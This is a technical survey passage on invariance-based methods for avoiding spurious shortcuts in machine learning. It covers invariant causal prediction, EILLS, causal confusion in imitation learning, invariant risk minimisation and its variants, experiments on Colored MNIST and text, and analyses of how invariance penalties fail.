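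For linear systems with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can find all of Y's parents, given unlimited data, if for each variable other than Y there is an environment that disturbs only that variable. One extra environment is enough if it randomly changes the noise in all of these variables at once.

Closely correlated variables cause another problem because they can stand in for each other. If {X₁, X₃} and {X₂, X₃} both pass, the method outputs only X₃, the variable they share. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen, 2017) recovers some of the lost information by also reporting that at least one of X₁ and X₂ must be a parent.

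The output is also empty when no subset passes, which suggests that an assumption is wrong. Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2023), in *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types*, applied their version of ICP to roughly ten real datasets and often got an empty output. Depending on the choice of environments, either every subset passed or none did. Anyone who gets an empty output should check whether every subset passed, which calls for more varied data, or none did, which calls for a different model or choice of environments.

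### Which splits count as environments

An analyst does not have to know which variables each environment disturbs. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) describes using varied data to mimic an intervention without performing one. Heinze-Deml and colleagues require that the variable marking the environment be neither a descendant nor a parent of Y.

A single dataset can also be enough if it includes a variable to split it on. Peters and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds when the data are split on any variable that Y does not affect, such as one whose value was set before Y's. Splitting on a parent of Y is also safe if that parent is among the inputs. If it is not, its direct effect on Y changes the regression on the remaining parents from one part of the data to another, and usually no subset of the inputs passes the test.

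Peters and colleagues used such a split to study which of 4,739 American school pupils later earned a bachelor's degree. One group lived within 10 miles of a four-year college and the other farther away. Of the 8,192 subsets of pupil attributes, 1,565 passed. Only two attributes had a 90% confidence interval that excluded zero: a higher test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it. The analysis assumes that distance has no direct influence on getting a degree, which is debatable because living near a college can make it cheaper to attend.

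Splitting on an effect of the label is much worse, because it can produce a confident wrong answer. Take the data from the first environment of the worked example, and put the examples with X₂ above zero in one group and the rest in the other:

- The empty set fails, because Y is higher on average in the first group.
- {X₁} fails, because a high X₂ is partly due to positive noise in Y. For a given X₁, Y is therefore higher in the first group.
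- {X₂} passes. X₂ already determines the group, so the group carries no further information about Y.
- {X₁, X₂} passes for the same reason.

The intersection is X₂, so ICP outputs an effect of Y and rejects the true cause. More data only makes this result more certain. The same error could happen if someone divided patients into environments by a treatment they received because of the diagnosis the model should predict.

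If there are several valid ways to split the data into environments, an analyst can try them all, but the significance level then needs a correction for the number of splits tried. Merging environments is also valid and gives each test more data, but it may hide the differences that make wrong subsets of variables fail.

### The number of subsets

Each additional variable doubles the number of subsets, so 20 variables give 1,048,576 and 30 give more than a billion. The search can sometimes stop early, because the output must be empty if the empty set passes or if two subsets with no variable in common pass. A non-empty output normally requires going through all the subsets.

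Peters and colleagues suggest reducing the number of subsets to test by assuming a maximum number of parents. With 20 variables and at most three parents, only 1,351 subsets remain. They also suggest first selecting promising variables with an ordinary method such as lasso regression. If this selection keeps all the parents with 95% probability, the overall guarantee drops from 95% to 90%. For each yeast gene, they selected ten candidate causes and tested the 176 subsets of up to three, instead of 2 to the power of several thousand subsets. These shortcuts help only when there are few parents, and recovering invariant structure is computationally hard in general.

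### Changes in the label's noise and hidden causes

ICP compares residuals as well as coefficients, so it fails when the noise in the label changes between environments. In the three-variable example from the first section, the slope on X₁ is 1 in both environments, but the residual variance is 10 in one and 20 in the other, so ICP rejects {X₁}. It also rejects every other subset and selects no variables, even though Y = X₁ is an invariant predictor.

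ICP can allow for a few environments that disturb the label. Peters and colleagues propose setting a maximum number of such environments and accepting any subset of variables that passes the test after up to that many environments are left out. This also makes it easier for wrong subsets to pass, so ICP may return fewer variables.

A hidden cause that affects only Y does no harm if its distribution stays the same across environments, because it acts like extra noise. A hidden common cause of Y and one of its parents is more serious. Suppose this hidden cause, H, has variance 1, X₁ is H plus noise, and Y is X₁ + H plus noise. If the noise in X₁ has variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, the slope of Y on X₁ is 1.5 in the first and 1.2 in the second. Both {X₁} and the empty set fail the test, so the output is again empty.

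Peters and colleagues describe a weaker test that can handle this case. It checks whether any coefficient γ gives Y − γX₁ the same distribution in both environments, without requiring the residuals to be independent of X₁. In the example, only γ = 1, the true causal effect, passes. But ordinary regression no longer finds γ, and the time needed for a brute-force search over coefficients grows exponentially with the number of variables.

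Hidden causes can also let a wrong subset pass the test. Peters and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, the output will even then contain only direct or indirect causes of Y, with high probability. For avoiding shortcuts, listing an indirect cause is a much smaller mistake than listing an effect.

### Nonlinear relationships and other kinds of label

If Y depends on the square of X₁, a fitted straight line will usually have different slopes in environments with different distributions of X₁, so a linear test can reject the true parents. The general condition to test is that Y is independent of the environment given the variables in the subset. Kook and colleagues cite a proof that, when one of those variables is continuous, no test of this condition can both limit false rejections and have useful power without further assumptions.

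Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared several practical tests in simulations. One test, which fits a flexible model to the pooled data and then compares the distribution of its residuals between environments, worked fairly reliably. All the tests had trouble finding the complete set of Y's parents when there were more than two.

Heinze-Deml and colleagues then applied nonlinear ICP to national fertility rates, with the continent as the environment and nine possible causes, including national income, education and two measures of child mortality. The results suggested that child mortality is a key cause, which agrees with an earlier study of Iran. This conclusion assumes that continent affects fertility only through the recorded variables, which seems doubtful because the data include nothing about attitudes to family size. The researchers themselves call their choice of variables debatable.

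Subtracting a prediction from the label makes little sense when the label is a category, or a survival time that is only known to exceed some value. Kook and colleagues extended ICP to such labels using transformation models, a family that includes logistic regression and the Cox model of survival. For each subset of variables, they fit the model and compute a "score residual", which for a yes-or-no label is the label minus its predicted probability, up to sign. They also predict the environment from the same variables. If the subset is invariant, the score residuals should be uncorrelated with the errors in predicting the environment.

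One test of the method used records of 9,062 critically ill hospital patients, about two-thirds of whom died during follow-up. The environment was the number of other illnesses a patient had. In an ordinary survival model, every predictor except race had a significant effect. Every subset of predictors that passed the invariance test included both cancer and age, so the method selected those two and left out sex, race, diabetes, dementia, coma score and disease group.

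This doesn't show that dementia or coma has no effect on survival, since ICP often misses real causes. The environment is also a problem. Kook and colleagues acknowledge that if the number of illnesses, or an unrecorded illness, directly affects survival, no subset of variables should pass a perfect test. Such an effect seems likely in critically ill patients. Cancer and age are plausible causes of death, so the result is reasonable but a weak test of the method.

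### Least squares with an invariance condition

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, replace the separate tests with a single objective, called EILLS. It finds weights β that minimise

Σₑ Eₑ[(Y − βᵀX)²] + γ Σⱼ 1{βⱼ ≠ 0} Σₑ (Eₑ[(Y − βᵀX)Xⱼ])²

Eₑ is the average in environment e, and the first term is the ordinary squared error. The second term penalises any correlation between the residuals and a variable with a non-zero weight. Ordinary least squares removes this correlation in the pooled data, but EILLS penalises it in each environment separately. The squared-error term prevents EILLS from returning an empty model, a result that Fan and colleagues see as a weakness of ICP.

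EILLS allows the variance of the label's noise to differ between environments, so it can solve the three-variable example on which ICP failed. The causal rule has a total error of 10 + 20 = 30 and a penalty of zero. A rule that uses X₂ can have an error as low as 1.9, but its penalty is at least 0.18γ. EILLS selects the causal rule when γ exceeds about 158 and a rule that uses X₂ when γ is smaller.

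In this section's worked example, EILLS keeps X₂ however large γ is, whereas ICP drops it. EILLS keeps it because weights of 1/2 on X₁ and X₂ have zero penalty in both environments and a total error of 1, compared with 2 for X₁ alone. Fan and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming, roughly, that if a subset includes variables correlated with the label's noise, its best regression differs between environments. They prove that EILLS finds the true weights when this assumption holds and γ is large enough. ICP's guarantee doesn't need the assumption, which is why its output is more conservative.

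The penalty jumps as soon as a weight moves away from zero, so ordinary gradient methods cannot minimise it directly. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) takes a different computational approach. It also describes several other successors to ICP, including Causal Dantzig, which assumes that environments differ by additive interventions, and Bayesian invariant prediction, which selects variables using hidden yes-or-no indicators. Invariant risk minimisation extends invariant prediction to features that a network learns.

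### When the learner can run its own tests

A robot or a game-playing program can act and observe the results, so it doesn't have to rely on the environments in the data. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses this ability to find the causes of an expert's actions. It studies behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict what an expert would do in each situation and then lets the model act.

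The main example is a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model that sees the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is already on. It predicts the driver's recorded actions very well, but on the road the light stays off until the model brakes. A model that cannot see the dashboard has to watch for pedestrians instead, and drives better. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which a robot learns to find a cup by looking for the bowl that always stood next to it.

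De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier driving-simulator experiment that found the same pattern. Models that received the car's past positions predicted held-out expert actions better than models without them, but had nearly twice as many collisions. Testing on held-out demonstrations could not reveal the problem because the expert was driving in those too.

De Haan and colleagues first train one network to imitate the expert from randomly chosen subsets of the inputs. The network also receives the list of inputs it can see, so it learns a policy for every subset at once. They then search for the right subset:

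1. Choose a subset and let the network act with it for one episode.
2. Record the total reward.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the reward from which inputs were visible.
4. Choose the next subset, favouring inputs that seem to raise the reward, and repeat.

The regression makes the search manageable by assuming that each input adds to or subtracts from the reward independently of the others. For 30 inputs, it needs 30 weights and a constant instead of a separate trial for each of about a billion subsets. If the learner has access to an expert but not to a reward, it can ask the expert what to do in the situations where the policies' actions differ most.

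In two simple control tasks, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs as a shortcut. Testing policies in this way identified the true causes within tens of episodes. In three Atari games, they printed the previous action on the screen and used a separate network to compress each picture into 30 or 50 numbers. The method clearly improved on ordinary cloning in all three games, and in two it matched a policy trained on compressed pictures without the printed action. Asking the expert did not work for the Atari games, probably because agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to the reward.

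The method needs causes and shortcuts to be separate input variables. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the inputs of one control task by a random rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 for the version that tests policies and from −140 to −165 for the version that asks the expert. Testing also requires running bad policies, which is harmless in a game but would be dangerous with a car on a real road.

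Later work reduces the need for such tests. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the previous action is the shortcut, so it can train entirely from recorded demonstrations. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) changes only the state in which an episode starts, and needs neither a reward nor further queries to the expert. In two simulated control tasks, its policy performed nearly as well as one trained with the misleading inputs removed by hand. *GABRIL* (2025) records where people look while they perform the task and uses this to guide the model's attention.

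## Training with an invariance penalty

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) needs named variables, which photographs and text do not supply. A given pixel may show a cow's flank in one photograph and grass in the next, so no fixed subset of pixels keeps the cow and excludes the background. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causal relationships hold between the objects in a scene, not between pixels. Testing every subset of pixels would also be infeasible, since even a 28-by-28 picture of a digit has 784 pixels and therefore 2^784 subsets.

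A model for such data has to learn its own features before the stable ones can be identified. The function that computes these features from the raw input is called a representation. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) learns a representation and enforces its stability in the same training run.

### The constrained problem

IRM divides a predictor into a representation Φ and a classifier w, which makes the prediction from Φ's output. With Rᵉ as the expected error in environment e, the problem is to

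minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than w

For squared error and cross-entropy, the best classifier outputs the average label given the features. The constraint therefore requires this average to be the same in every environment, for any feature values that occur in all of them. Suppose that 80% of the green photographs from one country show cows, and 90% of those from another. The best classifier using only background colour outputs 0.8 for green in the first country and 0.9 in the second, so a representation that contains only background colour violates the constraint. A representation that contains only the animal's shape satisfies it if animals of a given shape are cows equally often in both countries.

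In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) writes the constraint for cross-entropy and unrestricted classifiers as Y ⊥ E | Φ(X), where E is the environment. Nonlinear ICP tests the same condition, but with a subset of variables in place of the learned features Φ(X). With squared error, the constraint is weaker because it applies only to the average label, so the label noise may vary between environments, which ordinary ICP does not allow.

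A representation that discards all information about the input also meets the constraint if the average label is the same in every environment. The error term is there to rule out such useless solutions.

The problem is hard to solve as stated because checking a single candidate Φ means finding the best classifier for it in every environment, and training a network changes Φ slightly many thousands of times. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derive an approximation, IRMv1, that does not require finding those classifiers.

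### From the constraint to IRMv1

They begin by replacing the constraint with a penalty:

Σₑ [Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) + λ D(w, Φ, e)]

D measures how far w is from being the best classifier in environment e, and λ sets the weight of D relative to the error. The hard part is choosing D.

If w is linear and the loss is squared error, the best classifier in environment e is wₑ = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹E[ΦY]. Arjovsky and colleagues show that the squared distance between w and wₑ, the obvious choice for D, fails in the three-variable example, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Suppose Φ outputs X₁ and cX₂, and w = (1, 0), so the classifier uses only X₁. The number c controls how much of X₂ gets into the representation, and it should be zero.

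In the environment with s = 10, the best classifier gives cX₂ a weight of 10/(11c) to compensate for the scaling. As c shrinks toward zero, this weight and the classifier's distance from w grow without limit, but the distance drops to zero when c is exactly zero. Gradient descent on this penalty would therefore push c away from the correct value of zero.

Multiplying both classifiers by E[ΦΦᵀ] removes the matrix inverse and gives a better measure:

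D = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖²

This is zero exactly when w is a best classifier, and in the example it equals c²s². Here are the two measures at s = 10:

| c | Distance between classifiers | Version without the inverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.7 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty can still be reduced without making the predictor any more invariant. Halving all the features and doubling w leaves every prediction unchanged but cuts the penalty to a quarter, and repeating this makes the penalty as small as one likes.

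Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing w and training only Φ. This loses no generality, because Φ can do any rescaling or mixing of features that w would have done. They prove that, for linear predictors, w can be the number 1, so that Φ outputs the prediction. A weight vector v is then an invariant predictor for some linear representation exactly when vᵀ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 in every environment.

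This equation has a simple meaning. Take the model's predictions in one environment and multiply them all by a number close to 1. If that lowers the error, the model was not the best one for that environment. The derivative of the error with respect to the multiplier measures this for any convex loss, and its square is the penalty in IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (d/dw Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²]

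For a classifier, the multiplier changes how confident the predictions are. If colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, a model that uses only colour cannot have the right confidence in both, so the derivative will be non-zero in at least one.

Training estimates the derivative from a small batch of examples, and the square of a noisy estimate is too large on average because it includes the variance of the noise. With batches of 100 examples at s = 10, the squared estimate averages 4 for the causal rule, Y = X₁, even though its true penalty is zero. It averages only about 1.1 for the pooled rule from ordinary training, which relies mostly on X₂, so a penalty computed this way would favour the wrong rule.

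Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the derivatives from two separate batches. The errors in the two estimates are independent, so the product equals the square of the true derivative on average, although it can be negative for a particular pair of batches.

### The penalty in the three-variable example

For a rule aX₁ + bX₂ in an environment with noise s, the derivative in the penalty is

2b² − 2s[(a + b)(1 − a − b) + b(1 − b)]

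At the pooled rule (1/16, 15/16), this derivative is 0.59 when s = 10 and −0.59 when s = 20. The predictions are slightly too large in the first environment and slightly too small in the second. Ordinary training stops here because the two derivatives cancel. IRMv1 squares the derivatives before adding them, which gives a penalty of about 0.34 in each environment.

The derivative is zero for both values of s only if b = 0 and a(1 − a) = 0, which leaves the points (0, 0) and (1, 0). The first always predicts zero and has a total error of 60 over the two environments. The second is the causal rule, which has a total error of 30. The constrained problem therefore selects the causal rule using only the two training environments.

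With a finite penalty weight the result is less clean. The pooled rule has a total error of 1.9 and a total penalty of 0.69, so λ must exceed about 41 before the causal rule beats even the pooled one. At that weight, neither is the best available. The minimum lies in between, and it approaches the causal rule slowly as λ grows:

| λ | Weight on X₁ | Weight on X₂ | Total training error | Error at s = 10 if X₂ reverses |
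| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 1.9 | 74 |
| 41 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 7.1 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 18 | 16 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.055 | 27 | 11 |
| No limit | 1 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

Close to the causal rule, the penalty grows only with the fourth power of b along the path that keeps it smallest. Cutting an already small weight on X₂ to a tenth therefore takes a λ about a thousand times larger. The sample code that Arjovsky and colleagues provide uses a ratio equivalent to a λ of 100,000. Even then, the weight on X₂ is not zero, so the model would still make enormous errors in an environment where X₂ was set to one million.

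Such a large λ also creates minima close to (0, 0), separated from the good minimum by a ridge of high penalty. A model that starts with very small weights can settle there and predict almost nothing. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the problem is non-convex and that the outcome depends on where training starts.

### How many environments

Each environment contributes one equation to the penalty, so a few environments cannot determine all the weights of a large model. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear models with d inputs and a representation that keeps r independent features. If there are more than d − r + d/r training environments, and they differ enough from one another, a predictor that is invariant across them is invariant in all environments. When r is 1, the guarantee requires more than 2d − 1 training environments.

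The theorem doesn't require Gaussian data or a known causal graph, and the inputs may be an arbitrary linear mixture of stable and unstable parts. That makes it more relevant to pixels than ICP's guarantees. However, it can require more environments than necessary, as in the three-variable example, where it requires more than three when r is 1 although two were enough. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove an equivalent result for nonlinear models.

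"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested the linear case on simulated data with ten causes and ten effects of the label. Some versions added hidden common causes or mixed the inputs together. With three training environments, IRMv1 recovered the weights more accurately than ordinary training or ICP in all eight versions. ICP tended to reject most of the true causes along with the effects.

### Colored MNIST

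The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST (2019), the coloured digits mentioned in the first section. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from MNIST in three steps:

1. Give each picture a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 0.25 to get the final label.
3. Choose red or green to match the final label, then flip the colour with a probability of 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other, and 0.9 in the test environment.

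Because of the flipped labels, a perfect digit reader is right only 75% of the time, so colour is the better guide in training. These were the accuracies of small networks, averaged over ten runs, in per cent:

| Model | Training environments | Test environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on grayscale pictures | 73.5 | 73.0 |
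| Best possible invariant model | 75 | 75 |

IRM lost 16.6 points of training accuracy and gained 49.8 points in the test environment. Apart from the division of the data into two environments, it had no information that colour was the feature to ignore. Its test accuracy still came within about six points of that of a network trained on images without colour.

The penalty did not entirely stop the model from using colour. Among pictures given the same output, the share with label 1 still differed somewhat between environments, mostly at extreme outputs. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect there were too few examples at those outputs to estimate the difference.

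The test is also easy in some respects. Colour is a single feature that covers the whole digit, its link to the label is twice as noisy in one environment as in the other, and the digit shapes have the same distribution in both. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching the distribution of features within each label across environments could in principle work equally well here, though it would fail if some digits were more common in one environment.

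### What other penalties equalise

Several later methods also compare environments but equalise a different quantity. Krueger and colleagues' risk extrapolation (REx) penalises differences in error between environments. In Colored MNIST, this penalty favours using the digit over the colour, because a rule that uses the digit is wrong 25% of the time in both training environments, while a rule that uses colour is wrong 20% of the time in one and 10% in the other.

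In the three-variable example, REx would wrongly shift even more weight onto the effect, X₂, than ordinary training does. The causal rule has unequal errors, 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, because the label's noise differs. The only linear rule with equal errors is Y = X₂, which has an error of 1 in both. REx suits problems where the label is equally noisy in every environment.

Fishr measures how much the gradients vary between training examples within each environment, and equalises this variance across environments. It too is sensitive to changes in the label's noise. In the three-variable example, the causal rule's gradient on X₁ has a variance of 400 in one environment and 1,600 in the other.

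*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) replaces the penalty with a game between environments. Each environment has its own classifier, and the model predicts with the average of them all. Training updates the classifiers in turn, adjusting each one to reduce the averaged model's error in that classifier's environment. The game reaches an equilibrium when no classifier can reduce this error by changing alone.

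An equilibrium of this game must be an invariant predictor. Each environment can turn the average into any classifier by changing its own, so if it cannot lower its error, the average is already the best classifier for that environment. At equilibrium, this is true of every environment. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the equilibria and the invariant predictors are the same set, provided that sums and multiples of permitted classifiers are also permitted. Linear classifiers and some kinds of neural network meet this condition, so the method does not need IRMv1's restriction to a simple multiplier.

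In the three-variable example, a representation that keeps only X₁ gives an equilibrium, because a weight of 1 is best in both environments. If it also keeps X₂, one environment moves the average weight on X₂ towards 10/11 and the other towards 20/21, so the updates never converge. Ahuja and colleagues report accuracy similar to or better than that of IRMv1, with much less variation between runs.

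In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, Huh and Baidya propose MRI, which requires the average prediction for a given label to be the same in every environment, whereas IRM requires this of the average label for a given prediction. The practical version, MRI-v1, equalises only the average of prediction times label across environments. For a linear model this is a linear equation, so the problem has a single minimum and the starting point doesn't matter. Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all the unstable features from a linear model if there are more environments than unstable features and the environments are varied enough.

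The proof assumes that the distributions of the label and of the stable features do not change between environments. The three-variable example violates this assumption, and MRI fails on it. The average prediction for a given Y is (a/2 + b)Y in both environments, so every rule satisfies the full condition, including the pooled one. MRI-v1 requires a = −2b, and the best rule that meets this requirement always predicts zero.

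Huh and Baidya also found that results depend heavily on how the penalty is applied. On Colored MNIST with an ordinary penalty, IRMv1 averaged 23% accuracy in the test environment, with a standard deviation of 16 points across runs. Switching to an augmented Lagrangian raised this to 66%. This method adds a second term that builds up while the condition is violated, so a moderate penalty weight is enough. MRI-v1 scored 63% with the ordinary penalty and 65% with the augmented Lagrangian.

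A model can still rely partly on colour without any change in its accuracy. Suppose it adds up evidence from the digit and the colour, each coded as 1 or −1. If the digit has the larger weight, it decides every answer, so the accuracy is the same as if the model ignored colour. The model's confidence still varies with colour, which affects the test loss. On a second version of Colored MNIST, with the augmented method, IRMv1 had slightly higher test accuracy than MRI-v1 (91% against 90%) but a much higher loss (0.47 against 0.29).

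### Three kinds of shortcut in text

Lopez-Paz, who helped develop IRM, writes that the evidence that it works better than ordinary training "was limited". He attributes this to the difficulty of the optimisation and to labels carrying only a few bits of information, which leaves many rules possible. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026), one of the more favourable recent studies, tests IRMv1 on text under controlled conditions.

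They used three datasets. The tasks were to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, which of four topics a news article belongs to, and whether a film description is of a thriller or a romance. They treat the film task as anti-causal, because the genre shapes the description. In each dataset they created, one at a time, the three kinds of shortcut described in the first section:

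- **The label produces the shortcut.** They inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" or "sun", before every common function word. It matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.
- **A common cause produces both.** A hidden variable changed some of the labels and also chose the inserted word. The word misreported the hidden variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
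- **Selection links them.** They inserted nothing but kept mostly examples in which an existing trait fitted the label, such as long descriptions for romances and short ones for thrillers. These made up 70% of one environment and 90% of the other.

In the test data, the inserted word always pointed the wrong way, or every example had the atypical trait.

The model was DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, which turned each text into 768 numbers. Grunenwald and colleagues left DistilBERT itself unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on these numbers, so ordinary training and IRMv1 adjusted exactly the same weights. These are the accuracies, in per cent, on data resembling the training data and on data with the shortcut reversed:

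| Shortcut | Dataset | Ordinary, similar data | IRM, similar data | Ordinary, reversed | IRM, reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From the label | Book reviews | 81.4 | 75.8 | 11.7 | 67.2 |
| From the label | News | 81.0 | 76.9 | 41.7 | 79.8 |
| From the label | Films | 81.2 | 79.0 | 14.7 | 72.8 |
| Common cause | Book reviews | 86.9 | 83.3 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Common cause | News | 86.2 | 74.5 | 24.4 | 69.9 |
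| Common cause | Films | 74.0 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 69.1 |
| Selection | Book reviews | 84.3 | 78.8 | 54.4 | 72.1 |
| Selection | News | 92.6 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 83.6 |
| Selection | Films | 79.4 | 71.6 | 20.9 | 70.1 |

IRM did better on the reversed data in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but worse on similar data in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

The success on films depends on Grunenwald and colleagues having kept the genres balanced in every environment. In an anti-causal task, the right prediction changes with how common each label is. Suppose a word appears in 40% of thrillers and 10% of romances. If the two genres are equally common, a description containing the word has an 80% chance of being a thriller. If only a fifth of the films are thrillers, the chance is 50%. If the mix of genres differed like this between environments, an invariance penalty would discourage the model from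 using the word, even though it helps distinguish the genres.

They also varied how much the shortcut's strength differed between the two training environments. With no difference to use, IRM behaves like ordinary training. A small difference was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and accuracy on reversed data tended to rise as the difference grew.

The benefit also depended on how reliable the labels were. In the news task with inserted words, ordinary training scored 80.7% on reversed data when no training labels had been flipped, compared with 73.3% for IRM. When a quarter had been flipped, ordinary training fell to 30.9% and IRM scored 80.5%. This makes sense because clean labels let ordinary training find an article's real topic without help.

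Those last figures come from the experiments used to choose the penalty weight, which weaken the overall result in two ways. Grunenwald and colleagues picked a weight of 100 because it did well on the reversed data, which someone building a real system would not have. They also write that every version of IRM consistently beat ordinary training, but with the common-cause shortcut, ordinary training scored higher than IRM on all three datasets, at every penalty weight and every level of label noise, averaged over the shortcut strengths they tried. The common-cause rows in the table above are therefore less reliable than the others.

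### Gender and actors' names

Inserted words are artificial, so Grunenwald and colleagues also tested meaningful shortcuts. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labeled with profession and gender. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and resampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession 99% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and never in the test data. The model did not receive gender as an input but could infer it from names and pronouns.

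Over ten pairs of professions, average accuracy on the test data rose from 43.35% with ordinary training to 78.78% with IRM. The gain was larger for the five pairs whose biographies were most alike (28.3% to 72.3%) than for the five least alike (58.4% to 85.3%). Gender is less useful for prediction when two professions are easy to tell apart by their vocabulary.

IRM did not always solve the problem. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, it raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still slightly worse than guessing. For disc jockeys and paralegals, the gain of 6.6 points was smaller than the variation between runs. The researchers had flipped a quarter of the training labels because the vocabulary was otherwise so informative that gender would hardly have mattered. They also used a penalty weight of 1,000 instead of 100.

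Their last experiment used actors' names in film reviews. In 5% of the training reviews, the name of an actor was replaced with Morgan Freeman or Adam Sandler. Freeman went with positive reviews and Sandler with negative ones, always in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. The test presented each review in its original form, with the name that fitted its sentiment, and with the misleading name. These are the accuracies in per cent:

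| Test reviews | Ordinary training | IRM, λ = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 75.9 | 71.6 |
| Fitting name | 87.0 | 72.6 |
| Misleading name | 57.4 | 67.1 |
| All three together | 73.9 | 70.4 |

IRM made the model much less sensitive to the names but also worse at judging the original reviews. With a penalty weight of 10, it was slightly more accurate overall than ordinary training (74.5%), but the misleading name still lowered accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 18.6 for ordinary training. Larger reductions in the model's reliance on the names lowered its accuracy, probably because the names resemble useful words in DistilBERT's representation.

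At λ = 100, the misleading name lowered accuracy by only 4.9 points on average, but the average hides two opposite effects. Putting Freeman into negative reviews lowered accuracy by 14.8 points, while putting Sandler into positive reviews raised it by 5.1. The penalty had undercorrected for Freeman and overcorrected for Sandler.

The best weight also depended on how often the names appeared. When a quarter of the reviews contained one, a weight of 50 raised overall accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8% and cut the average effect of a misleading name from 29.1 points to 11.5. When only 5% contained one, the same weight lowered overall accuracy slightly.

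Grunenwald and colleagues acknowledge that they created or adjusted all of these shortcuts, and that real ones, such as differences in style between sources, are more diffuse and harder to isolate. They did not compare IRM with alternatives such as Group DRO. Freezing DistilBERT made the comparison fair but left only a linear classifier to train. People normally train the whole language model, and a model with that many trainable weights may be able to satisfy the penalty and still rely on the shortcut.

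## How invariance penalties fail

A model can have an invariance penalty of almost zero and still rely on a shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues proved their guarantee for linear models trained on many varied environments, but the method is mainly attractive for large networks, which people often have to train on only a few environments. Later work explains several ways the penalty fails, some of which can be at least partly fixed.

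### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a simple model of classification. The label y is 1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment, and each example has two groups of features:

- stable features: z_c = y·μ_c + Gaussian noise with variance σ_c²
- unstable features: z_e = y·μ_e + Gaussian noise with variance σ_e²

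μ_c and σ_c are the same in every environment, while μ_e and σ_e vary between environments. The input is a function of all the features, which can in principle be recovered from it. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each environment, so small samples don't cause the failures.

If that function and the model's representation are both linear, the result depends on whether there are more training environments than unstable features. If there are more environments, and they are not degenerate, every useful solution of the constrained IRM problem ignores the unstable features. If there are not, and the vectors μ_e are linearly independent, some representation that uses unstable features satisfies the constraint and has a lower error than the best predictor without them, so IRM selects a solution that uses unstable features.

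The proof combines unstable features into one feature that looks stable. For a combination p·z_e, where p is a unit vector, the best weight is 2(p·μ_e)/σ_e². If the number of environments is at most the number of unstable features, some p makes this weight the same in every environment.

Suppose there are two unstable features, all noise has variance 1, and the two labels are equally common. The unstable means are (0.5, 1.5) in one environment and (1.5, 0.5) in the other. Each feature's link to the label changes, but the mean of their sum is 2 in both. If there is also one stable feature with mean 1, the accuracies are:

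| Features used | Both training environments | Unstable links reversed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable feature | 84% | 84% |
| Sum of the unstable features | 92% | 8% |
| Stable feature and the sum | 96% | 28% |

All three predictors satisfy the invariance constraint, and IRM selects the last because it has the lowest error. The second row shows that a predictor can satisfy the constraint without using any stable feature. A third environment with means (0.5, 0.5) would solve the problem, since the sum then has mean 1 and no other combination works in all three. But a photograph could have hundreds of unstable features, and few datasets have that many environments.

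Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that more environments may not help when the model is nonlinear. They put a ball around each place where the training examples' unstable features concentrate, then construct a predictor that uses only stable features inside the balls and behaves like an ordinarily trained model outside them. With 1,000 unstable features of variance 1 and balls of squared radius 1,500, fewer than one training example in ten trillion falls outside. The penalty is therefore tiny, and no realistic amount of held-out data from the same environments would distinguish this predictor from one that uses only stable features everywhere.

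In an environment far enough from all the training environments, nearly every example falls outside the balls. If the unstable links also reverse strongly enough there, the predictor is wrong more than about 97% of the time. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several alternatives to IRM, including penalties on differences in error.

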